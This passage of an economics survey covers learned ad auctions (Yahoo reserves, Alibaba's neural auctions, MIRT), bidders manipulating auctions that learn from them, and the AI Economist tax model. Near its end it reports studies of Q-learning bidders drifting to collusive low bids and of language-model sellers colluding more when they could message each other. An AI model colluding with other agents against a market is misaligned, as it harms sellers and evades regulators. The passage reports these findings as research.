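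To fit the value distributions, Yahoo collected several weeks of bids on 461,648 keywords. For each keyword it calculated the average number of bidders, the average bid and the spread of the bids, leaving out the highest bid because the theory doesn't determine it. It then simulated equilibrium bidding for many lognormal distributions and picked the one that best matched those three numbers. The median optimal reserve was 20 cents, compared with the 10 cents Yahoo was charging. For a tenth of the keywords it was 72 cents or more. Yahoo moved most reserves 40, 50 or 60% of the way to the optimum, partly out of caution. In the model, a reserve set too high loses more revenue than one set too low by the same amount.

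Yahoo chose 438,632 keywords at random for the new reserve prices and left 23,016 at 10 cents as a control group. Ostrovsky and Schwarz compared 30 days in May and June with 30 days in August, after the new prices had fully taken effect. Pages for the treated keywords showed almost one ad fewer on average. Revenue per keyword rose by about 13% relative to the control group, but this estimate was barely distinguishable from chance. Removing a single control keyword cut it to about 8%. Changes in search volume between the two periods had distorted the estimate, as searches for Father's Day fell sharply and those for the Beijing Olympics rose sharply. When they held each keyword's volume at its earlier level, the gain fell to 2.7% but was highly statistically significant.

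| Keywords | Change in revenue |
|---|---|
| All | +2.7% |
| Optimal reserve of 20 cents or more | +3.8% |
| Optimal reserve below 20 cents | −9.2% |
| At least 10 searches a day | +3.3% |
| Fewer than 10 searches a day | −2.2% |
| Fewer than 5.5 advertisers on average | about +10% |
| 5.5 advertisers or more | about +2.5% |

As the theory predicted, reserve prices matter most where few advertisers compete. The predicted size of the gain is harder to check. For an illustrative keyword with an optimal reserve of 37 cents, the predicted gain from moving halfway to that level is roughly 12% with six bidders and 4% with ten. Keywords with many advertisers brought in 86% of the revenue, so the 4% figure is the fairer comparison, and the measured gain is somewhat below it.

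The theory did not predict the losses. Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest that losses on rarely searched keywords occurred because the estimates were poor and advertisers seldom revised their bids. For keywords whose optimal reserve was close to 10 cents, they suspect the cause was Yahoo's practice of discounting the reserve for popular ads. With the discount, a popular ad could face a reserve below 10 cents even after the keyword's reserve rose from 10 to 12 cents.

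### Scores from a neural network

Yahoo changed one number per keyword and kept its ranking rule. Alibaba let a neural network do the ranking on its shopping site, Taobao, where the company wanted clicks and purchases as well as revenue. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Multiple Performance Metrics with Deep GSP Auctions for E-commerce Advertising*, describe the first version, Deep GSP. For each ad, the network takes the bid b and other information x, such as predicted click and purchase rates, the product's price and the user's age. It returns a score

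r = b·π(b, x),

and the ads with the highest scores win the slots. In ordinary GSP, π is the predicted click-through rate. Training uses reinforcement learning, because the platform learns whether users click and buy only after it has shown them the ads. The reward is a weighted sum of the platform's aims.

With one slot, such a rule is truthful if a higher bid never lowers the score and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Deep GSP meets both conditions only approximately. Training penalises the network wherever its score falls as the bid rises, much as RegretNet penalises regret. Finding the exact price would mean rerunning the network with many bids, and the platform has only about ten milliseconds. The platform therefore divides the next ad's score by π(b, x), as though π did not depend on the bid.

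An example from the paper shows how much this shortcut can matter. Three ads with bids of 10, 2.40 and 1.30 and click rates of 10%, 20% and 30% compete for two slots. GSP shows the first two and earns 0.87 per page. Ranking by a score proportional to bid^0.4 × (click rate)^0.7 selects the first and third, earns 1.33 and attracts more clicks. But the first advertiser pays 9.54 per click, when a bid of 8.89 would have kept her slot. If she bids 8.90 instead of 10, she keeps the slot and pays about 8.90, so she gains by bidding less than her value. Charging each advertiser exactly the lowest bid that keeps their slot would earn 1.24. The comparison also assumes that she still bids 10 after the new rule doubles her price from 4.80.

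The shortcut did less damage on Taobao's data because the trained π hardly varied with the bid. Prices charged averaged between 0.988 and 1.009 times the exact price, though overcharges and undercharges can cancel out in an average. The single-slot version scored between 0.98 and 0.99 on a measure based on small changes to bids, where 1 means truthful.

Zhang and colleagues also studied how advertisers fare when the platform changes its objective. In a simulation that switched from maximising revenue to maximising clicks, advertisers kept only 64% of their earlier utility. A penalty on such losses could keep them at 99.9%, but the platform then achieved only 73% of what it could have achieved on its new objective.

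### Neural Auction and a different kind of bidder

*Neural Auction* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes Alibaba's second version, whose scores can't fall as the bid rises. The network calculates 100 upward-sloping linear functions of the bid and divides them into five groups. It takes the largest value in each group and uses the smallest of those five as the score. Simple arithmetic then gives the critical bid. Suppose an ad's score is the smaller of 2b and b + 1, where b is the bid, and the next ad scores 3. The first function reaches 3 at a bid of 1.50 and the second at 2. Both must reach 3, so the winner pays 2. The formula printed in the paper would give 1.50 because it swaps two subscripts, presumably by mistake.

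The network also receives a summary of the competing ads, since the same ad may deserve a different score against different rivals. The summary leaves out the bids so that an advertiser can't change her rivals' scores by changing her own bid. During training, a softmax replaces the strict ranking and gives each ad a probability of winning each slot, which allows the network to be trained by gradient descent, but the live system uses strict ranking.

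Critical bids don't make an auction with several slots truthful in the usual sense. In the earlier example, an advertiser gained $56 by dropping to the second slot. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that each bidder is what economists call a value maximiser. She wants the highest slot available at a price within her limit, and considers price only when choosing between equal slots. She does best to report her limit, because a lower bid can only lose her a slot, and a higher one can only win her a slot priced above her limit. In the example, a value maximiser would keep the top slot at $0.80 a click.

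Many advertisers on Taobao ask for as many clicks or purchases as possible within a budget or an average cost, and software then works out the most to bid for each page view. These limits depend on what the advertiser pays for other page views, unlike the fixed private values in Myerson's model. An advertiser who must average $1 a click can offer more than $1 on one page if she has paid less on others. If a new auction rule charges her more, her software has to lower her limits, and her bids would fall even though she bid honestly each time.

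Some of the features that Alibaba's engineers supply to the network depend on bids, so advertisers can still gain slightly by bidding falsely. To measure this gain, Liu and colleagues treated the logged bids as the advertisers' true limits and tried 100 false bids for each bidder on 1,000 page views. No false bid won a better slot within the advertiser's limit, and the best ones cut payments by an average of 0.03 to 0.12%. If winners had paid their bids, the reduction would have been 13 to 22%.

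### The live results on Taobao

Both systems ran on real traffic. The table gives changes per page view of an ad.

| System and aim | Compared with | Length | Revenue | Clicks | Purchases | Value of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep GSP, revenue only | GSP | 1 day | +5.2% | +3.1% | +0.8% | −2.0% |
| Deep GSP, all aims | GSP | 1 day | +1.8% | +6.2% | +5.9% | +3.7% |
| Neural Auction, one extra aim at a time | Hand-weighted GSP | 15 days | Held equal | +11.6% | +31.3% | +16.2% |
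| Neural Auction, all aims | GSP | Nearly 2 months | +5.7% | +18.9% | +14.7% | +14.5% |

The Deep GSP test used 1% of Taobao's traffic on 1 August 2020. The Neural Auction test used 1% from 25 January to 8 February 2021, about a billion auctions. Its baseline ranked ads by a fixed weighted sum of expected revenue and one other aim. The three gains in that row come from separate settings, so the platform did not get them all at once. In the same tests, Deep GSP raised clicks and purchases by 6.4% each and the value of sales by 2.8%.

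Alibaba built these systems, ran the tests, chose the baselines, and published the gains without margins of error. No outside group has the data to repeat the tests. The increases in clicks and purchases are large and reflect what users did, so they are good evidence that using the learned scores led to more suitable ads. The revenue figures are weaker evidence because they also depend on what advertisers bid.

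### When one ad changes the value of another

GSP and both of Alibaba's systems rank ads one by one. On a social feed, the clicks an ad attracts also depend on the posts around it. *MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ad for outdoor equipment. If the advertiser bids low, the platform may place the ad just below a friend's hiking post, where many people click on it. A higher bid may move the ad up the page, away from that post, and bring fewer clicks. No payment rule can make such an auction truthful, since truthfulness requires that a higher bid never bring fewer clicks.

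Two earlier systems, CGA and NGA, use neural networks to account for these effects when arranging ads, and discourage misreporting with a penalty like RegretNet's. Elahi and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, rebuilt both systems for their own setting and found that advertisers could gain more than 10% of their utility by misreporting.

MIRT, published in October 2026, is truthful by construction. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, first generates a list of complete feeds without access to the bids. The auction then picks the feed with the highest combined value of advertisers' bids and ordinary posts' worth to users, and charges VCG payments calculated over that list. This is an affine maximiser with equal weights and the value of the ordinary posts as the boost. Advertisers can't influence which feeds are on the list, so they have no reason to misreport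 their values.

Suppose the list has two feeds and both advertisers value a click at $1.

| | Clicks on ad 1 | Clicks on ad 2 | Value of posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Feed B | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The auction picks feed B. Advertiser 1 pays nothing, because feed B would have won without her, and she gains 0.04. If she bids $1.50, feed A wins with a total of 0.22 against 0.20 for feed B. She gets more clicks, but she pays 0.07, the amount everyone else loses because of her bid, and her gain falls to 0.03.

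The guarantee depends on accurate click predictions. If feed B would actually bring ad 1 only 0.01 clicks, the advertiser earns 0.01 by being honest and 0.03 by lying. In the paper's experiments, the mechanism uses the true click rates, but a real platform has only estimates, which may be less accurate for some arrangements than for others.

Choosing a good list without seeing the bids is difficult. In the main test, each feed contains 6 of 10 available ads and all 18 posts, which allows about 10²⁶ arrangements, and the list contains between 32 and 512 of them. For each list, training draws eight sets of bids from an assumed distribution and rewards the network for the value of the best feed under each set, so the network learns to produce feeds that suit different bids. If the assumed distribution were wrong, MIRT would still be truthful, but its list would be worse.

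All the evidence for MIRT is offline and comes from users, posts, ads and bids that Elahi and colleagues generated artificially. With 256 feeds on the list, MIRT achieved a total value of 32.5, against 31.1 for CGA and NGA. A search with access to the bids, which could not serve as a truthful auction, reached 32.2. When bids followed an exponential distribution, advertisers paid 2.76 under MIRT and 3.26 under CGA, though the CGA figure assumes that they bid honestly even though they could gain by lying. When the distribution included a few very high bids, advertisers paid about twice as much under MIRT as under CGA.

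### What a split test can detect

A revenue gain in a live test predicts the gain from a full launch only if advertisers would bid the same way after the launch. The one-day test of Deep GSP gave them almost no chance to react. A fifteen-day test gives plenty of time to bidding software, which recalculates with every page view, but is short for a firm that reviews its advertising budget once a month. A two-month test should be long enough for both.

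Even a long test of a new auction rule may give advertisers little reason to change their bids. When a platform splits its traffic by page view, an advertiser's campaign normally runs under both the old and new rules. Suppose a lower bid would raise her profit by 10% under the new rule and reduce it by 1% under the old one. If the new rule covers 1% of pages, lowering her bid everywhere would reduce her total profit by about 0.9%, so she has no reason to do it during the test. After a full launch, the same change would raise her profit by 10%. If she did change her bid during the test, the change would apply under both rules, so comparing them would miss much of its effect, however long the test ran.

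Budgets can make a small test misleading in the same way. Deep GSP raised revenue by 5.2% in a test on 1% of Taobao's traffic, which increased advertisers' total spending by only about 0.05%. For the same gain on all traffic, advertisers would have to spend 5.2% more. Those with fixed budgets could not, so they would run out of money earlier or bid less.

Yahoo's experiment was better suited to capturing such reactions because it split keywords instead of page views. Every search for a treated keyword used the new reserve, so advertisers had a full incentive to revise their bids on it, and they had notice before the measured month began. The 2.7% therefore includes whatever rebidding occurred by August, though Ostrovsky and Schwarz did not measure it separately. The measured gain could still be too small, because an advertiser whom the new reserve priced out of one keyword could have moved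 her money to a control keyword.

Experiments on display ads, which appear on publishers' own pages, suggest that these reactions are real. Choi and Mela (2018), in *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, found that setting a reserve raised a publisher's revenue by 32%. The published version, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, reports a gain of 35% over having no reserve. Choi and Mela also found that advertisers raised their bids when the reserve went up. In a second-price auction, a bidder who only compares price with value would have no reason to do that. Their explanation is that advertisers need to reach a minimum number of people, so when a higher reserve shuts them out of some auctions, they bid more to win others. The reaction helped the seller in this case, but it also means that a value distribution fitted to bids under one reserve may be wrong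 under the next. A platform that refitted the distribution to the higher bids could conclude that its ads had become more valuable and raise the reserve again.

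## Bidders who adapt to an auction that learns from them

A series of auctions can give bidders a reason to lie even if each one is truthful, because truthfulness is defined for a single auction under a fixed rule. If a platform fits its reserve prices to past bids and then applies them to the same advertisers, each bid affects both the current sale and the terms of later ones.

### A refusal that lowers the next price

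Suppose a seller offers a buyer an item for 0.6 today and will offer her an identical one tomorrow. If she accepts, tomorrow's price is also 0.6. If she refuses, the seller concludes that her value is low and asks for 0.3. In a one-off sale, neither offer would give her a reason to misrepresent her value, because her best choice would be to accept any price below it.

The buyer values each item at 0.8. Let δ be the worth to her today of one unit of gain tomorrow. If she accepts both offers, she gains 0.2 + 0.2δ. If she refuses the first and accepts the second, she gains 0.5δ. Refusing therefore pays if

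0.5δ > 0.2 + 0.2δ, which means δ > 2/3.

If the sales continued forever and one refusal permanently lowered the price to 0.3, δ would only have to exceed 0.4 per round. An advertiser who enters thousands of auctions a day hardly cares whether a gain comes in this auction or the next, so her δ is almost 1.

In the two-round case, a buyer with value v accepts the first offer only if v is at least 0.6 + 0.3δ, so a fully patient buyer (δ = 1) refuses unless her value is at least 0.9. If her value is uniform on [0,1], the seller earns an average of 0.57 over the two rounds from an honest buyer, but only 0.30 from a fully patient one. He would earn 0.50 from either buyer by ignoring her first answer and charging 0.5 in both rounds.

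### How much a patient buyer costs the seller

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, extend this problem to T rounds. They were motivated by display advertising, where many auctions attract only one bidder, so the reserve price is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the same bidder may return thousands of times a day. They also cite a study by Edelman and Ostrovsky, which found that bidders in search advertising behaved strategically and that this reduced revenue.

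In their model, the seller announces a pricing program and the buyer then picks her best strategy against it. She weights a gain in round t by γₜ, which never rises over time. Her horizon, T_γ, is the sum of these weights. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, her horizon is at most 100 rounds, however many rounds there are.

Cumulative regret, the usual measure of a learning program, is the total it loses compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. This measure is useless when buyers adapt to the program. If a buyer who values the item highly refuses every price above one cent, the best fixed price is one cent, and a program that learns to charge one cent has almost no regret. Amin and colleagues instead measure "strategic regret", which is how much less the program earns than the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

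They prove that for any pricing program there is some buyer against whom strategic regret is at least T_γ/12. The proof treats the whole sequence of sales as a single auction. For each value v, it averages the results of the buyer's best strategy over all rounds, using her weights. The resulting chance of receiving the item and expected payment become the outcome for a buyer who reports v in the single auction. That auction is truthful because a buyer with value v can't gain by copying the strategy of a buyer with any other value.

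But no truthful auction can collect every buyer's full value. When values are uniform on [0,1], the average value is 1/2 and the best truthful revenue is 1/4, so for at least one value the seller falls short by 1/4 or more. Multiplying this shortfall by the horizon T_γ gives a lower limit on strategic regret of T_γ/4, though Amin and colleagues use a smaller constant. If the buyer doesn't discount the future, T_γ equals T and the loss never shrinks as a share of revenue. The seller can then do no better than repeat the best one-off auction, whatever he has learned.

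The seller can do better against an impatient buyer. Amin and colleagues' simplest program starts at a price of 1 and cuts it by a small fixed percentage after each refusal. Against a buyer with a constant value, its strategic regret grows no faster than T_γ·√T. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) shows that strategic regret must grow at least as fast as √T for a broad family of such programs. It also presents a program outside that family that penalizes the buyer for refusing prices below her value. This program's strategic regret is within a factor of about log T of the lower limit for all programs.

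### Choosing which values to display

With several bidders, the seller fits a value distribution for each. Tang and Zeng (2016), in *How to Manipulate Truthful Prior-dependent Mechanisms?*, ask which distribution a bidder would want the seller to see. In their model, each bidder picks a false distribution and bids as if her values came from it. The seller takes these distributions to be true and runs Myerson's auction for them.

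If two bidders have values uniform on [0,1] and one bids honestly, the other can gain by bidding almost nothing every time. The seller concludes that her value is always close to zero, which makes her virtual value close to zero too. The honest bidder's virtual value, 2v − 1 for a value v, is negative half the time, so the low bidder wins half of the auctions and pays almost nothing. She gains 1/4 per auction on average, compared with 1/12 if she bid honestly.

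When both bidders manipulate, the result is a first-price auction in disguise. Write r for the virtual value that a bidder displays when her true value is v, and x(r) for her chance of winning with it. Her average gain works out as the average of

x(r)·(v − r),

which is exactly what she would gain in a first-price auction by bidding r. Choosing which virtual values to display is therefore the same problem as choosing first-price bids. The first-price equilibrium, in which each bidder bids half her value, corresponds to displaying a uniform distribution on [1/4, 1/2], so a bidder with value v bids 1/4 + v/4. The seller then earns 1/3 instead of 5/12, and each bidder gains 1/6 instead of 1/12. A plain second-price auction with no reserve also earns 1/3, so the seller gets nothing from his data.

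Tang and Zeng find the same for a second-price auction with fitted reserves when bidders have the same distribution and may display only regular distributions. If they may display any distribution, no symmetric equilibrium exists. The model assumes that bidders can keep up the display long enough to convince the seller, who never suspects it. Real sellers may be less trusting, but the calculation shows how much the deception is worth to bidders who can manage it.

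### Training a bidder against the fitted auction

In *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions* (2019), Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet built a neural network that finds a strategy for bidding against a seller who learns from past bids. One bidder is strategic, and the others bid their true values. The seller updates each bidder's reserve price to the one that would maximize revenue given that bidder's past bids.

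The main trick, which they call thresholding, can be worked out by hand. For values uniform on [0,1], an honest bidder faces a reserve of 1/2. Suppose she goes on bidding honestly above 1/2, but below it bids

b(v) = 1 / (4·(1 − v)).

When an item is worth 0.2 to her, she bids about 0.31. For any b between 1/4 and 1/2, she now bids at least b with probability 1/(4b). When the seller calculates what she alone would pay, every reserve in that range earns him 1/4, so he has no reason to prefer 1/2. If he picks 1/4, all her bids meet it. She sometimes pays more than an item is worth to her, but she wins many auctions that the old reserve would have denied her. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) describes this as paying the seller extra in exchange for a lower reserve.

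Thresholding alone raises her average gain against one honest rival from 0.083 to about 0.132. The network also changes her higher bids, and her gain reaches 0.141. The network was hard to train directly because the best reserve can jump when bids change only slightly. In one case, it jumped from 0.18 to 0.58 and cut her gain from 0.14 to 0.09. Nedelec and colleagues therefore replaced the reserve in the formula with a smooth test of whether each bid's virtual value was positive, then trained the network by gradient descent.

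The table gives the strategic bidder's average gain when all values are uniform on [0,1].

| Auction and her behaviour | 2 bidders | 4 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted reserves, honest | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| Fitted reserves, strategic | 0.141 | 0.048 |
| Fitted Myerson auction, strategic | 0.246 | 0.079 |
| Second-price with no reserve, honest | 0.166 | 0.050 |

The 0.246 is close to the 1/4 that Tang and Zeng calculated. Myerson's auction is easier to exploit because it uses the fitted distribution to decide who wins as well as to set reserves. The auction favors a bidder who appears weak, and she has no competition when her rivals all bid below their own reserves. Manipulation is less profitable with more bidders, but with four it still nearly doubles her gain in the Myerson auction.

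These results assume that she knows how her rivals bid, that they don't respond, and that the seller updates at once with perfect knowledge of her bids. The results matter for learned auctions in general. GemNet, for example, is exactly truthful for a bidder who faces its menus once. If a seller retrained it every month on the same bidders' bids, the guarantee would not cover what a bidder could gain next month by bidding differently now.

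### Buyers who learn from past payoffs

Search engines rarely publish how they set reserves, so a buyer may not be able to work out her best response. She can instead use software that tries different bids and moves towards those that have paid well. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) cite a study which found that Bing advertisers' bids were largely consistent with this kind of learning. They ask how much a seller can earn from a buyer whose software guarantees that her average regret per round shrinks to zero.

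A seller can extract nearly the entire value of a buyer who uses one of many standard bidding programs. The programs at risk are "mean-based", meaning they almost never choose a bid whose total past payoff is well below that of another bid. EXP3 and multiplicative weights, two of the best-known learning algorithms, are both mean-based.

In Braverman and colleagues' example, the buyer's value is drawn at random each round. It is 1/4 with probability 1/2, and 1/2 or 1 with probability 1/4 each. The average value is 1/2, and the best fixed price earns the seller an average of 1/4 per round. The seller allows only a bid of 0, which gets nothing, or a bid of 1, which gets the item. The item is free for the first half of the rounds and costs 1 in the second half. The buyer's software keeps a separate record for each value.

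- When her value is 1, she bids 1 throughout, since she never pays more than the item is worth.
- When it is 1/2, her record for bidding 1 grows by 1/2 a round in the free half and shrinks by 1/2 a round afterwards. It reaches zero only at the end, so she also bids 1 throughout.
- When it is 1/4, the record grows by 1/4 a round and then shrinks by 3/4. It reaches zero after two thirds of all rounds, and she stops.

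The seller collects 1 in every round between the halfway point and the two-thirds point, and in half the rounds after that, for an average of 1/3 per round overall. He can get as close as he likes to the full 1/2 by offering more bids, each with its own free and expensive stretch. He doesn't need to know the value distribution, because the same schedule works for every distribution.

The buyer's software meets its guarantee, since with a value of 1/2 she ends with zero, no worse than if she had always bid 0. But if she had copied what she does when her value is 1/4, she would have stopped earlier and kept two thirds of what she gained in the free half. Braverman and colleagues therefore design software that also has no regret relative to how it would have played with any lower value. A buyer with no such regret is like a bidder who can't gain by reporting a lower value. Her average results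 then satisfy the conditions for a truthful auction, so the seller earns at most what Myerson's price would bring, plus an amount per round that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

A simpler precaution is never to bid above value, which blocks the scheme above but protects the buyer only partially. In the same example, the seller can accept bids of 1/2 in every round and, after the first third of the rounds, bids of 1/4 as well. When the buyer's value is 1, her total gain from bidding 1/2 stays ahead of what bidding 1/4 would have earned her until the very end, so she pays 1/2 throughout. The seller earns 7/24 per round, compared with 1/4 from the best fixed price. For some distributions of the buyer's value, the seller's advantage over the best fixed price has no upper limit.

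Continuing to overpay seems foolish only to someone who knows the schedule, because the software can't tell whether a run of high prices is temporary or permanent. With several buyers, the better software still limits the seller to Myerson's revenue, but giving items away early becomes harder because the seller must also choose who gets them. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) shows that even a seller who knows every buyer's software can't earn more on average than the highest value among the buyers, because each buyer could always have bid nothing. The auction format also matters. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) reports a 2024 result that learners who adjust their bids by gradient ascent can't be manipulated in repeated first-price auctions.

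### Low bids without an agreement

Learning software can also hurt the seller. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulates two bidders who both value an item at 1 and choose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. In both first-price and second-price auctions, the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to bid 0.95.

Each bidder uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that stores an estimate Q(b) of the long-run payoff from each bid b. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. After each auction it updates the bid it used:

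Q(b) ← 0.95·Q(b) + 0.05·[payoff + 0.99·(highest Q)].

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. Average revenue was 0.95 in second-price auctions and 0.24 in first-price auctions. The bidding programs have no memory of past rounds, so they can't punish a rival for bidding more, as human cartels do.

One possible explanation is that a second-price auction has a bid that is best whatever the rival does, which may be easier to learn. But auctions in which the winner pays a mixture of the two bids have no such bid, and the ones closest to the second-price format still always ended in competition. Another possible explanation is that random trials rarely find a profitable higher bid in a first-price auction, but limiting trials to neighbouring bids changed little. The starting bids didn't explain it either, because second-price bidders that started low returned to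 0.95 with enough experimentation.

The best-supported explanation is a downward pull on bids that exists only in first-price auctions, where a winner gains by lowering her bid to just above her rival's. Suppose an item is worth 1 to each of two bidders. If both bid 0.3, each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One discovers that bidding 0.4 wins every time and earns 0.6. The other starts losing and eventually moves to 0.4 too, and each then earns only 0.3 on average. Their stored estimates for a bid of 0.3 still reflect what it earned earlier, so both drift back to it. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added an artificial pull towards lower bids, bids also fell in second-price auctions.

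Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won raised bids to nearly competitive levels. After each auction, the software could then update its estimate for every possible bid, including those it hadn't made, so it learned at once that a bid of 0.3 earns nothing against a bid of 0.4. Google began to supply this information in 2019, when it moved its display-ad auctions to the first-price format. Adding a third bidder raised revenue but didn't end the low bidding.

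A seller who learned from the low bids would greatly underestimate these bidders' value. Yahoo's method of inferring values, which assumes that bidders are in equilibrium, would give an estimate of about 0.29, one step above their average bid, when the true value is 1.

Later work disputes how far the result extends beyond this software. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) links the low revenue to specific implementations of Q-learning in which both bidders use the same program. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, reports little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) treats such low bidding as certain to break down eventually but able to last a long time. Banchio and Skrzypacz still found low bids after 100 million auctions with constant experimentation, which is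 long enough to matter to an advertiser.

The same cause also operates outside auctions. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) recounts Banchio and Mantegazza's finding that similar programs can learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because their estimates become linked, which they call "spontaneous coupling". Each program treats its rival as a fixed part of its surroundings, although the rival is learning too. The behaviour is also hard to regulate, because under competition law regulators look for communication between firms, and here there is none.

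### Language models as bidders

Language models learn about auctions during training, so they don't need a million rounds of practice before they bid. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) concludes that differences between auction formats follow the same order for language models as for people. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they may bid differently.

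The description of an auction's rule may matter as much as the rule itself. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), language models bid under different instructions in second-price auctions and in clock auctions, where the price rises step by step and each bidder decides only whether to stay in. Some prompts set out a decision tree or state the best strategy, and one describes the second-price payment as a "price to win" that the other bids determine. The paper's subtitle states its conclusion: "Simple Mechanism Interfaces Steer LLM Agents". A platform with a learned auction could describe it to such bidders as a menu if the rule has that form, which RegretNet's rule does not.

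Unlike Q-learners, language models can also talk to one another. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) simulated a market in which models acted as buyers and sellers, and the price of each trade was halfway between the two offers. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message one another and less under regulatory oversight. Mixing models from different developers didn't always reduce collusion. The market's rule stayed fixed, as it did in *Engineering Simplicity*, so neither experiment tests whether a language model would give up a sale now to get better terms later.

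### Defences and their costs

A seller can make manipulation less profitable by reacting slowly. Suppose the earlier buyer with value 0.8 is in a sale that never ends, and the price drops from 0.6 to 0.3 only after several refusals in a row. If each round counts 10% less to her than the one before, requiring nine refusals is enough to make honesty her better choice. If each counts 1% less, the seller must require 92, and if she doesn't discount at all, no delay is long enough. The delay hurts the seller and honest buyers with low values. During a nine-round delay, a buyer whose value is 0.5 gets nothing, and the seller forgoes nine sales at 0.3.

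Amin and colleagues' second program applies the same idea to values that change from round to round. It works in phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase, it tries every price and then charges the most profitable one until the phase ends. Longer trials force a dishonest buyer to give up more good purchases, but they also keep the seller charging prices he knows are poor. For a million rounds and a horizon of about 32, the guaranteed limit on strategic regret is on the order of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the theoretical minimum is on the order of 32.

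Setting each bidder's price from other bidders' data removes her influence over her own price. Amin and colleagues note that when every buyer is new and prices depend only on earlier buyers, bidding honestly is automatically best. The method works well only if the other bidders resemble her. Suppose their values are uniform on [0,1], so the seller charges 0.5. If her values are uniform on [0,2], he earns 0.375 from her on average instead of the 0.5 he could have earned. If her values are uniform on [0,0.5], he sells her nothing. Bidders may also gain a new reason to lie, since a high bid can raise a rival's reserve price and force that rival out of the auction.

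Nedelec and colleagues note that earlier defences mostly assume either that bidders are nearly identical or that there are very many of them. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (2020) presents learned reserve prices under which honest bidding remains the best long-run strategy, even for buyers who look ahead. It also treats Yahoo's omission of the highest bid from its estimates as a safeguard against manipulation. The omission limits the strongest bidder's influence on the estimates, but the other bids still affect them.

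Noise weakens the link between a bid and the next price. In the two-round example, suppose that after a refusal the seller asks for 0.3 or 0.6 with equal chance. A fully patient buyer with value 0.8 now gains 0.40 by accepting both offers and 0.35 by refusing the first, so she accepts. With values uniform on [0,1], the seller's average revenue rises from 0.30 to about 0.41. This is still below the 0.50 from a fixed price, and half of the honest buyers who should have been offered 0.3 are offered 0.6 instead. Noise does less harm when the seller pools data from many bidders, because a small random change to the price can then hide any one bidder's effect on it. When one advertiser supplies most of the data, the change has to be large.

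The most reliable defence is to avoid fitting the auction's rule to bids. Tang and Zeng prove that if the rule doesn't depend on the displayed distributions, no bidder gains by displaying a false one. For two bidders with uniform values, a second-price auction without a reserve earns 1/3. That is 20% less than Myerson's auction earns when bidders display their true distributions, but the same as it earns once both bidders manipulate it. With only one bidder, an auction without a reserve earns nothing, so the seller must base the price on something other than that bidder's bids.

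## The AI Economist, which trains a tax-setter and taxpayers together

An income tax has to depend on what people earn, and people decide how much to earn with the tax in mind, so a government can't protect itself by ignoring what they do. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained simulated workers and a simulated government together, then compared the resulting taxes with those from Saez's formula. Most of the team worked at Salesforce Research. Another member, David Parkes of Harvard, also helped build RegretNet and GemNet.

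### The problem that Mirrlees set

The economist James Mirrlees gave the tax problem its standard form in the 1970s. In it, people differ in skill, meaning how much they can earn in an hour. The government wants to move money from high-skill to low-skill people, but it observes only income, which also depends on effort.

Suppose one worker can earn 20 an hour and another 10. Both work 40 hours, so they earn 800 and 400. The government takes 150 from anyone who earns 800 and gives 150 to anyone who earns 400, which leaves the skilled worker with 650. But she could instead work 20 hours, earn 400 and collect the 150, for a total of 550. If 20 hours of free time are worth more than 100 to her, she will do that, and the government will have no tax to hand out. It has to leave her enough to make the longer hours worthwhile, much as Myerson's seller has to charge high-value buyers less because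 they could pretend to have low values.

A tax schedule therefore works like an auction menu. It sets how much a worker keeps at each income, and each worker picks the income she prefers. The government looks for the schedule that gives the highest social welfare once everyone has picked.

### Saez's formula

In 2001, Emmanuel Saez expressed the solution in terms that a government can try to measure. The marginal rate τ(z) is the share of an extra dollar that the government takes from somebody with income z. Saez's formula for the best rate is

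τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z)·e(z)).

- e(z) is the elasticity of income, the percentage change in income when the share of an extra dollar that people keep rises by one percent. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the tax rate goes from 20% to 28%, people keep a tenth less of each extra dollar and their income falls by about 5%.
- a(z) = z·f(z) / (1 − F(z)), where F(z) is the share of people who earn at most z and f(z) is the density. It is large where many people earn about z and few earn more.
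- G(z) is the average value that the government places on an extra dollar for people who earn more than z, on a scale where the average over the whole population is 1. A government that cares mostly about the poor has a G(z) close to zero at high incomes.

The formula balances two effects of raising the rate slightly on a thin slice of income at z. Everybody who earns more than z pays a little more tax, and the government values each dollar it moves at 1 − G(z). People whose income ends in the slice now keep less of their last dollar, so they work less and the government loses tax revenue. They lose almost nothing themselves, because their last hour of work was barely worth the effort. At the best rate the two effects are equal:

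(1 − F(z))·(1 − G(z)) = f(z)·z·e(z)·τ/(1 − τ).

Dividing by 1 − F(z) and solving for τ gives Saez's formula. If G is 0.5 and a is 2, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a tax rate of 50%, and an elasticity of 1 gives 20%.

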